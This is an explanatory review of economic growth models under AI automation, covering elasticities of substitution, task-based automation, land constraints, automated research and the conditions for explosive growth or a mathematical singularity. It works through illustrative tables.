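# AI and Long-Run Economic Growth: The Range of Possible Outcomes and the Evidence for Their Probabilities

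## How growth models work, and how a possible future differs from a probable one

Long-run economic growth is the sustained rise, over decades, in what an economy produces per person. Economists study it with growth models, small sets of equations that link output to the workers, machines and knowledge used to produce it. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon replace all human labour. He was wrong about the timing, but economists have kept asking what would happen to growth if it ever did. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of this literature, lists four possibilities: growth could slow down or turn negative, it could settle at a permanently higher rate, the growth rate could rise without limit, or output could, in the equations, reach infinity at a finite date.

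### Two regularities

Growth theory starts from two patterns that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957. Over the long run, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share, the fraction of national income that workers receive as pay, stays roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek's revised *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), which the *Annual Review of Economics* published in 2026, treats a break in these two patterns as the mark of an AI transformation.

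The first pattern is clear in the United States. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, plots average income per person over about 150 years against a line that rises 2% a year, and the two stay close except during the Great Depression and the Second World War. At 2% a year, income doubles every 35 years and grows nearly twentyfold in 150. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during this period, but none of them raised the trend growth rate. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay concludes, in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that AI will probably add only modestly to growth for a decade or two. Jones mentions another possibility, that the great inventions kept growth from slowing, in which case AI may only sustain the 2% rate for a while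 longer. The steady 2% rate is also recent, since growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution.

The second pattern, a constant labour share, holds less closely. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. In American business outside farming, it was about 65% in the early 1950s (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary bureau data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A share that has fallen twelve points in seventy years is hard to call constant, but it is still far from zero, the level it approaches in models where machines take over all work.

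### Machines, workers and diminishing returns

A production function is a rule that gives the output an economy can make from the inputs it has. A common version is

Y = F(K, A × L)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is the level of technology, which multiplies what each worker can do. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, so that twice the capital and twice the labour make twice the output. They also usually assume that competing firms pay each input what its last unit adds to production. With that second assumption, a production function yields the labour share as well as output.

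Adding capital without adding workers brings diminishing returns. In the textbook production function Y = K^(1/3) × (A × L)^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital, A is technology and L is labor, capital earns a third of income, about its historical share in rich countries. With technology and labor fixed, eight times as much capital yields only twice the output. Machines also wear out, and as their number grows, replacing them takes more of each year's saving while each new machine adds less output. Eventually all saving goes to replacement, and output per person stops growing.

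So capital alone cannot explain 150 years of steady growth, but rising A can. If A grows by 2% a year and the workforce stays the same size, the economy can settle into a path on which capital and output also grow by 2% a year. Capital then grows in step with effective labour, and the shares of income going to capital and labour stay constant. The model therefore reproduces both of Kaldor's patterns.

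### The elasticity of substitution

All of this depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when machines become 1% cheaper relative to wages. If machines become 10% cheaper and ε = 0.5, firms use about 5% more machines per worker, and machines' share of their spending falls. If ε = 2, firms use about 20% more, and the share rises.

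Inputs are gross complements if their elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, with an elasticity of zero, because left shoes are no use without right ones. Food and other goods are weaker complements, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods and handmade goods are substitutes, so people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as they became plentiful.

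The difference becomes very large as one input accumulates. The table shows the output of one worker with more and more machines, in hypothetical economies that start out identical, with half of income going to wages. Output follows the standard constant-elasticity formula, Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε, and technology does not change.

| Machines per worker | Output if ε = 0.5 | Labour share if ε = 0.5 | Output if ε = 2 | Labour share if ε = 2 |
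|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 4.3 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 30 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 266 | 3% |

When the two inputs are complements, output never exceeds 2, however many machines there are, because the single worker is the bottleneck. That worker earns nearly all the income. When the inputs are substitutes, adding machines is enough to sustain growth, and the labour share shrinks towards zero, but wages need not fall. In the bottom row of the substitute economy, for example, the worker earns 3% of output that is 266 times its original size, or about sixteen times the original wage.

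Most estimates put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at or below 1. Trammell and Korinek see the central question about AI as whether and when it will raise that number enough for capital to drive growth without labour. The same arithmetic applies to the elasticity between whole tasks or products, written σ. Conversable Economist notes that software spending is about 2% of the US economy. If all software became free tomorrow, output would rise, but not without limit, because software cannot replace land, energy or a delivered meal.

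### Where technology comes from

The technology term A stands for ideas, which economists call nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Every factory can use the same pump design at the same time, but each pump can serve only one factory at a time. Jones (2025) argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per person. Having more people look for ideas can therefore make everyone richer.

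How fast the stock grows is the subject of the idea equation, which Jones introduced in 1995:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology, ∝ means "in proportion to", and L is now the number of researchers. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. The exponent λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up discovery, and it is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists call models built on this equation semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but the supply of researchers ultimately depends on population, which the model takes as given.

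For technology to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty. That gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_L

where g_L is the growth rate of the research workforce. The ratio λ/β, the returns to research, is written r from here on. Take r = 1/3, close to the best-known estimate for the whole US economy. Research effort then has to grow by 6% a year to keep technology growing by 2%, and every doubling of technology multiplies the effort needed by eight. Jones (2025) calls this the Red Queen theory, after the character in Lewis Carroll who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

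Even without AI, 2% growth is not guaranteed. Jones attributes only around 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth. Part of the rest came from a rising share of people working in research, and that share cannot rise forever.

If machines could do research, research effort could grow with technology instead of with population, because the economy produces computers. In the simplest case, each doubling of technology also doubles research effort. If r = 1, the extra effort just offsets the greater difficulty of further progress, and growth continues at a constant rate. If r is above 1, growth speeds up, and if r is below 1, growth fades unless something else sustains it.

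### Three shapes of growth

"Faster growth" can mean several different things, which are easiest to tell apart by how long each doubling of output takes. The table gives the number of years until each of three invented economies has doubled its output once, twice, and so on. The first grows by 2% a year for ever. The second starts at 2%, and its growth rate itself rises by 2% a year, reaching about 3% after twenty years and 15% after a hundred. In the third, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

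| Doublings of output | Constant growth | Rising growth rate | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 years | 26 years | 35 years |
| 2 | 70 | 43 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 105 | 56 | 61 |
| 5 | 175 | 75 | 68 |
| 10 | 350 | 104 | 69.9 |

The rising-rate economy becomes extremely rich, but its output is finite at every date. In the third economy, the doubling times add up to 35 + 17.5 + 8.75 + … years, a sum that never exceeds 70, so output doubles infinitely many times within seventy years. This is a mathematical singularity, and it arises when the growth rate increases in proportion to the level of output. Trammell and Korinek call the second shape a Type I growth explosion and the third a Type II. Both are explosive growth if the term means growth whose rate keeps rising. Some authors reserve it for growth above a fixed threshold, such as 30% a year, which the rising-rate economy would take about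 135 years to reach.

The singularity path also looks unremarkable for a long time. Its growth rate starts at 1.4% a year, rises to 2% after twenty years and 5% after fifty, and reaches 10% only after sixty.

Trammell and Korinek point out that basic physics rules out infinite output, and eternal growth at 2% as well. They take seriously the possibility that an economy follows one of these curves for some time, until land, energy or some other input that is not scarce today becomes the limit. A singularity in a growth model is therefore best read as a claim that growth accelerates for some years, without specifying when the acceleration ends.

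### From "if" to "how likely"

Results in growth theory are conditional on their assumptions. If capital becomes a gross substitute for labour throughout production, growth accelerates and the labour share falls. If machines do the research, r is above 1 and no other input holds them back, growth becomes explosive. A reader can accept that these conclusions follow from the assumptions and still think the assumptions very unlikely to hold.

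The economists who build these models are mostly careful to distinguish possible outcomes from probable ones. Trammell and Korinek state that they "do not offer assessments of the probability of particular scenarios". Their survey closes with a table of twelve cases, and long-run growth rises in eleven of them. That proportion is not a probability, because every case assumes that AI has already automated production, research or both, and the number of cases reflects which variants theorists found worth working out. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) likewise attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios for 2030. Jones goes a little further and calls an acceleration "distinctly possible", which is a judgement about the world, but he gives no number. He and Christopher Tonetti describe the results of their simulations of the future as "inherently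 speculative", though grounded in the history of automation.

Getting from a conditional result to a probability takes two further ingredients: how likely the conditions are, and how likely it is that the model is the right one. In symbols,

P(outcome) = sum over models of P(model) × P(outcome's conditions hold, given that model)

The first factor contains structural uncertainty, which is not knowing which model is right, and the second contains parameter uncertainty, which is not knowing the right numbers to put into a model. Structural uncertainty matters here because models that fit the past equally well can predict different futures. For more than a century, technology has grown at a roughly constant rate while the number of researchers multiplied. The semi-endogenous explanation is that ideas got harder to find. A rival explanation is that research hits a ceiling, for instance because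 experiments have to run one after another, so extra researchers add almost nothing. Trammell and Korinek observe that the usual data determine the ratio of λ to β but not whether both are large or both are close to zero. If a billion artificial researchers were added, the first model would give a burst of growth, while in the second the growth rate would rise slowly to its ceiling and stay there.

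Suppose, with invented numbers, that one economist gives the semi-endogenous model a weight of 70% and the ceiling model, which rules out explosive growth, the other 30%. She thinks that if the semi-endogenous model is right, there is a 40% chance that machines will take over research this century with r above 1. Her probability of explosive growth is therefore 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. A colleague who gives the semi-endogenous model a weight of 30%, and the takeover a 10% chance if that model is right, arrives at 3%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of about nine even though they agree on every theorem.

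Evidence can change such weights only to the extent that it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and when it is near 1, even a perfectly accurate observation is almost no help in choosing between the hypotheses. Korinek and colleagues face this problem with the economic data to date, which show muted effects of AI on the labour market. Muted effects are what one would expect if AI is going to matter little, but also at the very beginning of their extreme scenario, because almost all of the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027.

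## Theory: models in which machines replace labour in production

If machines are plentiful and nothing else is scarce, the economy can keep growing without human labour. If some tasks still need people, or if land runs short, those limits determine how fast it grows. The models below differ mainly in which limits they include.

### Machines that can do every job

Suppose a machine can do any job a person can do. Output is then a simple sum:

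Y = A × K + B × L

Trammell and Korinek begin with the case economists call perfect substitution, in which yearly output is AK + BL. K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what one machine and one worker produce in a year. Since output includes new machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

In this model, each extra machine adds the same amount of output, whereas in the previous section's textbook economy it added less than the one before because the same workers had to run more machines. Once machines produce nearly everything, their number grows at the saving rate times A, minus the rate at which they wear out. If a machine produces 40% of its own value each year (A = 0.4), people save 25% of income, and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 25% × 0.4 − 5% = 5% a year indefinitely, with no inventions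 or additional workers. The labour share, BL/(AK + BL), falls towards zero.

If machines also improve, growth accelerates. If A rises by 2% a year, existing machines produce 2% more each year and also build new machines faster. With the same saving and wear, growth rises from 7% to 17% after 35 years, when A has doubled, and to 37% after 70. Aghion, Jones and Jones derive this result in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and class it as a Type I explosion.

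Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about saving, growth would keep accelerating even if people responded to such wealth by saving less. In this model the interest rate equals A, so the reward for postponing consumption keeps rising. Growth would stop accelerating only if people's willingness to trade present for future consumption fell fast enough as they grew richer.

Consumption can grow rapidly even if machines cannot do every kind of work. Suppose machines can build more machines without human help, but people still help to produce the goods and services that households buy. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in those consumer industries is exactly 1 and capital earns a third of the income there, a stock of machines that grows by 30% a year raises consumption by 10% a year, and the labour share in those industries stays at two thirds.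 If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of human labour limits consumption. Trammell and Korinek set aside the first case because it relies on an elasticity of exactly 1, but it shows that rapid growth is compatible with a stable labour share.

### Tasks that only people can do

Automation has so far proceeded task by task. In 1998 Joseph Zeira built a model in which output requires many tasks and machines take them over one at a time. He assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which makes the long-run growth rate of output per person equal to the growth rate of technology divided by one minus the share of tasks that machines do. If that share rises from a third to a half, growth rises by a third, such as from 2% to 2.7%. Aghion and colleagues point out that the model conflicts with the historical record, because automation has continued since the Industrial Revolution,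 but for most of the twentieth century neither growth nor capital's share of income rose much.

Their remedy is to set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1. Let b be the share of tasks that machines can do, and measure machines and workers so that one unit of either does one unit of a task. Firms spread the machines evenly over the automated tasks and the workers evenly over the rest, so output is

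Y = [b × (K/b)^ρ + (1 − b) × (L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As K grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and output approaches a ceiling:

Y → L × (1/(1 − b))^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 4 units of output per worker if machines do half of all tasks, 100 if they do 90%, and 10,000 if they do 99%. At 100% the ceiling disappears and the economy becomes the one in the previous subsection, where machines can produce without labour. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the ceiling far more than automating the first few. Economists call the tasks that hold output down weak links. Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

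The ceiling rises whenever machines take over another task. If they take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, output per worker grows by 2% a year in the long run (again with σ = 0.5). Growth is no faster after 230 years, when only a tenth of the original human tasks are left. In a simulation of this kind by Aghion and colleagues, labour still earns about two thirds of income even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. This results from the cost disease that William Baumol described in 1967. Machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend a falling share of their income on them, while the tasks that still need people become relatively expensive. Agriculture, for example, has automated heavily, and its share of the economy has fallen towards zero.

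Automation in this model has the same effect as making workers more productive. When machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, each task still done by people gets twice as many workers, and those were the tasks limiting output. The machines are divided among more tasks, so each automated task gets fewer of them.

Firms gain from automating a task only while each automated task has at least as much capital as each human task has labour. When machines can do 90% of tasks, this requires 9 units of capital per unit of labour, and at 99% it requires 99. Trammell and Korinek note that if there are never enough machines to do every task that could be automated, firms use people and machines side by side on the same tasks. The two are then perfect substitutes at the margin, and growth follows the first model even before machines can do everything.

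The path of output therefore depends heavily on the pace of automation, which Aghion and colleagues take as given because they see no reliable basis for modelling it. In one of their simulations, general technology improves by 2% a year and tasks are automated at the pace that keeps capital's share of income constant for 150 years, yet growth speeds up throughout. A stable labour share is therefore weak evidence against a coming acceleration, at least in models of this kind.

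### What free machine work would be worth

The same algebra gives the gain from machines that are infinitely productive at part of the economy. Split output into X, the tasks that the machines take over, and R, everything else. The production function in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, adds them in this form:

Y^ρ = X^ρ + R^ρ

If firms pay each input what its last unit adds, X earns a share s = (X/Y)^ρ of income, and R earns the remaining share, 1 − s = (R/Y)^ρ. Rearranging the second equation gives R = Y × (1 − s)^(1/ρ). Now let X become infinite. Because ρ is negative, X^ρ becomes zero, and new output equals R. Dividing by the old output, and using 1/ρ = −σ/(1 − σ), gives

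new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this to software and to half of labour's two-thirds share of income.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | +0.9% | +2.0% | +6.2% |
| Half of labour's share (s = 1/3) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 as their baseline. The 19% in the table equals the gain that Conversable Economist quotes from Jones for replacing all cognitive labour. The post describes cognitive labour as half of all economic inputs, but the formula gives 35% for a half and 19% for a third. The results are very sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.9, making a third of the economy free would multiply output by 38, and at 1 or above output has no limit.

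The formula also holds everything else constant, including the number of people doing the remaining work. That makes it a poor guide to the long run, when displaced workers can change jobs and firms can invest. The next table takes the 19% case, with σ = 0.3, and relaxes these assumptions one at a time. The calculations assume that displaced workers are as good at the remaining jobs as the people already doing them, and that no automated task goes back to people.

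| What adjusts | Output | Total labour income |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and displaced workers stay idle | +19% | −11% |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks | +48% | −63% |
| They move, and capital catches up with output | +169% | +169% |

In the middle row, twice as many people work in the remaining jobs while the stock of other machines stays the same, so an extra worker adds little and pay collapses. In the last row, firms have built the equipment those workers need, and the labour share is back at two thirds. Spread over twenty years, a 19% gain adds 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, and a 169% gain adds about 5. How much free cognitive work would raise growth therefore depends partly on how well displaced workers can do the remaining jobs, for example whether an accountant can become a good electrician. The elasticity σ does not capture this.

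### Land and other fixed factors

Even machines that do all human work need space, energy and materials. To include them, Trammell and Korinek add a factor in fixed supply, which they call land:

Y = A × F(K, L)^α × W^(1 − α)

A is now general technology, W is land, F combines machines and people, and α is the share of income that machines and people earn together. Once machines can replace people, F grows as fast as the stock of machines, and that stock grows as fast as output in the long run. So g_Y = g_A + α × g_Y, which rearranges to

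g_Y = g_A/(1 − α)

If production also needs land, extra machines bring diminishing returns because land does not grow with them. Growth then settles at a constant rate instead of accelerating, but the rate can be high. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5%. At 5%, capital's share α is 0.95 and long-run growth is 20 times the growth rate of technology. Today capital earns about a third of income, so the multiple is 1.5, and an economy growing by 2% a year has technology growth of about 1.3%. With the same technology growth, that economy would end up growing by about 27% a year. If land earned 20% of income, it would grow by less than 7% a year.

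After full automation, growth would take a long time to reach its long-run rate, so that rate is a poor forecast for the first decades. Suppose people save 25% of income, 5% of machines wear out each year, machines at first produce a third of their own value annually, and land's share of income is 5%. Growth then begins at 4.5%, passes 10% after about fifty years and reaches only about 16% after a hundred.

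The equation also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is exactly 1. If it is lower, land is a weak link, and the formula from the previous subsection gives the ceiling on output. With a 5% land share, infinitely productive machines would multiply output by 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3, by 20 at 0.5 and by 8,000 at 0.75, unless technology also made land use more efficient. A twentyfold gain is about what the United States has achieved in the past 150 years.

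Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will limit growth soon. The share of income paid for resources is small and not clearly rising, and humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. They also cite estimates that the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is far below 1 in the short run but rises over longer periods. However, we cannot infer from today's low resource share what the share would be if the number of machines rose a thousandfold. Although the physical limits are distant, the economic limits depend on how quickly people can build power stations and open mines.

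### Rising wages and new tasks

Full automation may happen even if robots are expensive, because growth raises wages until robots are worth buying. Trammell and Korinek formalise this old idea with a model in which firms can turn ordinary equipment into robots that do human work. Firms start to build robots once capital per worker exceeds a/(1 − a) times the price of a robot that replaces one worker, where a is capital's share of income. If a is one third, the threshold is half the robot's price.

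Suppose a robot costs $2 million and an economy has $250,000 of capital per worker. If capital per worker grows by 2% a year, it will reach $1 million in 70 years, and robots will then be worth using even if their price has not fallen. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth and a collapsing labour share are likely at some point, whether or not current data show any sign of them. They assume that machines able to do all work are possible at some price, and that wages keep rising until that price is worth paying. If growth fades first because there are too few researchers, the economy may never reach that point.

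The main force offsetting automation is the invention of new tasks. In a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018, researchers can either automate existing tasks or invent new ones that people do at first. If the two proceed at the same pace, machines' share of tasks stays constant, and so do the growth rate and labour's share of income. This fits the past well, since jobs such as web developer did not exist a century ago. But Trammell and Korinek argue that this balance cannot last forever, because people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and machines that matched all of them could also do any new task.

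Jones and Tonetti also point out that if every task is essential and σ is below 1, adding a task can reduce output, because each new task is another possible weak link. They therefore keep the list of tasks constant and model progress as new ways of doing the same tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with satellite-guided tractors.

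### What happens to wages

Pay can rise while the labour share falls, as in the previous section's table. In the simplest cases, what happens to wages depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If better and more numerous machines are the only source of growth, wages rise in proportion to output raised to the power 1/ε. At ε = 2, they grow with the square root of output. At ε = 5, the table's 266-fold rise in output would only triple wages. Under perfect substitution, machines add nothing to what a worker produces, and wages stay at B.

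The economist Restrepo reaches a similar result in a model of an economy run on computing power. The economy eventually automates all the work that growth depends on, though people may still do some supplementary work. Wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

Wages can also fall, because people and robots compete for capital. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two sectors, one run by robots alone and one where people work with equipment. When robots improve, investors move capital out of the equipment that makes workers productive. If capital earns a third of income in the human sector, a doubling of robot efficiency cuts wages by 29%. With the same capital share, workers' productivity has to grow at least half as fast as robot efficiency to keep wages from falling.

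Land puts further pressure on wages, because more machines share the same land with the same people. With a 5% land share and technology that improves only machines, wages fall in the long run if ε is above 20, meaning that machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people, and rise if it is below 20.

Economists have also calibrated the task model with a finite date for full automation. In the version that Trammell and Korinek review, wages first rise, as workers concentrate on fewer and scarcer tasks, and then fall and stagnate at a low level. They consider the initial rise robust, but not the later fall and stagnation. Because the model's productivity terms are not directly observable, a second set of parameters fits the same data equally well but gives a different wage after full automation.

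Within a single occupation, the effect of automation on pay depends on whether any weak link remains. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. The number of radiologists and their pay have risen since Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do much more than read scans, so automating 75% of their tasks can raise their pay. Driving is nearly all of an Uber driver's work, so a self-driving car lowers the driver's pay. Some demand for people might survive even full automation, for example in childcare, sport and religious services, where customers may care that a person does the work. Trammell and Korinek think economic theory cannot predict what such work would pay.

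### The outcomes and their assumptions

None of these models makes growth slower simply because machines take over production. The argument for a slowdown concerns AI's effect on research. Aghion and colleagues show that if some steps of invention need people, AI could make it easier for rivals to take an inventor's business. This would discourage investment in human research and could slow growth or even end it. A singularity also depends on research, which the next section covers.

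| Outcome | Assumption that yields it | Labour share and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | Some research steps need people, and AI lets rivals take an inventor's business sooner | Labour keeps a positive share; wages slow with output |
| One-off gain | σ below 1, and machines do a fixed set of tasks | Depends on whether workers can move and capital can catch up |
| Higher constant rate, with people still essential | σ below 1, and machines take over a larger constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year than before | Share settles above zero; wages rise with output |
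| Higher constant rate, with machines doing everything | Full automation, with either constant technology or a land elasticity of 1 | Share falls to zero; wages may rise, stagnate or fall |
| Accelerating growth | Machines are gross substitutes for people, technology keeps improving and no fixed factor binds | Share falls to zero; wages rise with imperfect substitution and can stagnate or fall with perfect substitution |
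| Singularity | Machines also do the research, and each discovery speeds up the next by enough | Share depends on whether machines also replace people in production |

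## Theory: models in which machines do the research

The models in the previous section mostly took the growth of technology as given. If machines also do research, that growth depends on the economy itself. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines discover more technology. But ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so each round of this loop can still have a smaller effect than the one before.

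### Replacing researchers with machines

The idea equation is g_A ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. Trammell and Korinek replace L with the stock of machines, K, on the assumption that machines have become gross substitutes for people in research. People still limit the production of goods, so output is roughly proportional to A × L, with L now standing for the whole workforce. Capital grows in step with output, so K is proportional to A × L too. Substituting gives

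g_A ∝ A^(−β) × (A × L)^λ = A^(λ − β) × L^λ

Technology now affects its own growth in two ways. It makes further ideas harder to find, which contributes the −β, and it increases the number of artificial researchers, which contributes the λ. With a constant population, automating research makes growth explosive if β < λ and sustains it without an explosion if β = λ. If β > λ, growth fades. The threshold is r = 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research.

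With r = 1/3, growth therefore still depends on population. For the growth rate to stay constant, (β − λ) × g_A must equal λ × g_L, which gives

g_A = λ/(β − λ) × g_L = r/(1 − r) × g_L

At r = 1/3, the long-run rate of technology growth rises only from g_L/3 to g_L/2. If population grows by 1% a year, replacing every researcher in the world with machines raises technology growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. The gain becomes large only when r is close to 1. At r = 0.9, the same change raises growth from 0.9% to 9%.

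*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that AI alone can speed up, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. According to the paper, some writers have treated full automation of AI research as sufficient for this. It may not be, because automation creates the loop but the value of r in the equation above determines whether the loop strengthens or weakens.

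Trammell and Korinek also expect a burst of rapid growth before the economy reaches its long-run rate, as more computers are used for research. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At r = 1/3, a hundredfold increase in research effort, beyond what growing output pays for, would eventually raise technology tenfold. Spread over fifty years, this would add nearly 5 percentage points a year to growth. The burst could also have permanent effects if it brought forward the machines that automate production.

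There are reasons to think r would be higher for artificial researchers than for people. Hiring more people adds separate minds that communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can make AI systems larger as well as more numerous, which could raise λ. Larger systems might also consider combinations of existing ideas that are too big for one person to hold in mind, which could lower β. The average ability of human researchers has probably fallen as a larger share of people have gone into research, but the best AI model can be copied without any loss of ability. Estimates of r for computer chips and software are above 1. These points weaken the case for applying estimates from human research to machines, but they do not show that r would exceed 1 across the whole economy.

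### Why a small change in the exponent matters

With a constant population, the equation for research automation has a simple solution. If growth is g0 when automation begins, then after t years it is

g(t) = g0/(1 − (λ − β) × g0 × t)

The table shows three invented economies that all start out growing at 20% a year (continuously compounded). If λ is 0.75, the three columns correspond to r = 0.88, r = 1 and r = 1.15.

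| Years since automation | λ − β = −0.1 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 17% | 20% | 25% |
| 25 | 13% | 20% | 40% |
| 45 | 11% | 20% | 200% |
| 50 | 10% | 20% | Singularity |

This happens because each doubling of technology changes how long the next one takes. In the right-hand column, every doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. As in the earlier singularity example, these times add up to a finite total, here 50 years. In the left-hand column, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and the total grows without limit. The sign of λ − β determines whether successive doublings take less time or more, whereas an ordinary parameter, such as the saving rate, changes how fast an economy moves along its path.

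The date of the singularity still depends on the starting growth rate. If the economy in the right-hand column began at 2% instead of 20%, it would reach its singularity after 500 years. A growth path can therefore be mathematically explosive but have no practical importance for anyone alive today.

### Automating production as well

So far people have remained the bottleneck in production. Trammell and Korinek next let machines do part of the work in both places, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between people and machines. Holding population constant, the two equations are

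Y ∝ A × K^α and g_A ∝ A^(−β) × K^ξ

where α is capital's exponent in production and ξ its exponent in research. The exponent ξ reaches λ when machines can replace researchers entirely. Since capital grows in step with output, K ∝ A × K^α, which rearranges to K ∝ A^(1/(1 − α)). Putting this into the second equation gives

g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1 − α) − β)

Growth is explosive if ξ/(1 − α) > β, or equivalently if ξ/β > 1 − α. The returns to research required for explosive growth therefore fall as machines take on more of production.

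| Capital's exponent in production (α) | ξ/β must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 (people are the bottleneck in production) | 1 |
| 1/3 (about capital's share today) | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.95 (full automation, land earns 5%) | 0.05 |

At ξ/β = 1/3, the condition requires α above 2/3, about twice today's value. But in the fourth row's economy, which is already at the threshold of a singularity, people still do essential work and earn a third of income. This result depends on an elasticity of substitution between people and machines of exactly 1. If they are gross complements in production, capital's share falls as machines accumulate, and the feedback loop weakens unless automation keeps moving into new tasks.

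Land hardly matters in this version, because a 5% share leaves α at 0.95. It matters more if natural resources are gross complements to everything else, because their share of income then rises as machines multiply. Growth starts to slow once that share is large enough to reverse the inequality. With r = 1/3, that happens when natural resources earn a third of all income, compared with less than 5% today. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating both production and research in the near future would still bring a substantial period of accelerating growth, even if resources eventually ended it.

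### A network of research sectors

A single r for the whole economy leaves out the tools that some fields supply to others. Better chips help software researchers, for example, and better software helps chip designers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research elsewhere. The model has a technological feedback loop, which runs from one research sector to another, and an economic one, in which higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

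A simplified example with three sectors shows how the strengths combine. Suppose artificial research effort is the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending on computers. Let f be the share of a sector's research that machines do, again with an elasticity of 1 between people and machines. If research effort grows by 1%, software efficiency eventually grows by f × r per cent, using the values of f and r for software, and computing power per dollar grows by f × r per cent, using those for chips. General technology responds in the same way, and output, which pays for the computers, grows by 1/(1 − α) times as much. The loop is explosive if

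(f × r for software) + (f × r for chips) + (f × r for general technology)/(1 − α) > 1

As an invented example, suppose r is 0.7 for software, 3 for chips and 1/3 for everything else, and α is 1/3. If machines do all software research and 5% of research in the other two sectors, the sum is 0.7 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.875, and growth is not explosive. Raising the 5% to 10% gives 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.05, which makes growth explosive, although no sector passes the threshold by itself. A sector with a high r can therefore have a large effect even when machines do little of its research, and an analysis of software alone can miss an explosion that the whole network would produce. Davidson and colleagues' own simple simulation produces a singularity within six years.

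### Which feedback loops reach a singularity

All these models use power laws, in which a quantity grows in proportion to some power of itself. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this choice affects the conclusion. His A is a measure of AI capability or efficiency rather than of an economy's technology, but the mathematics is the same. He writes the feedback in a general form, dA/dt = f(A), so that the speed of improvement can depend on the current level in any way. The time A takes to climb from its starting level A₀ to infinity is

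t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, there is a singularity. If it is infinite, A is finite at every date, though it can still grow faster than any exponential.

| Speed of improvement f(A) | Path of A over time t | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| A^0.999 | In proportion to t^1000 | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A × log A | Double exponential | No |
| A × (log A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
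| A^1.001 | Hyperbola | Yes |

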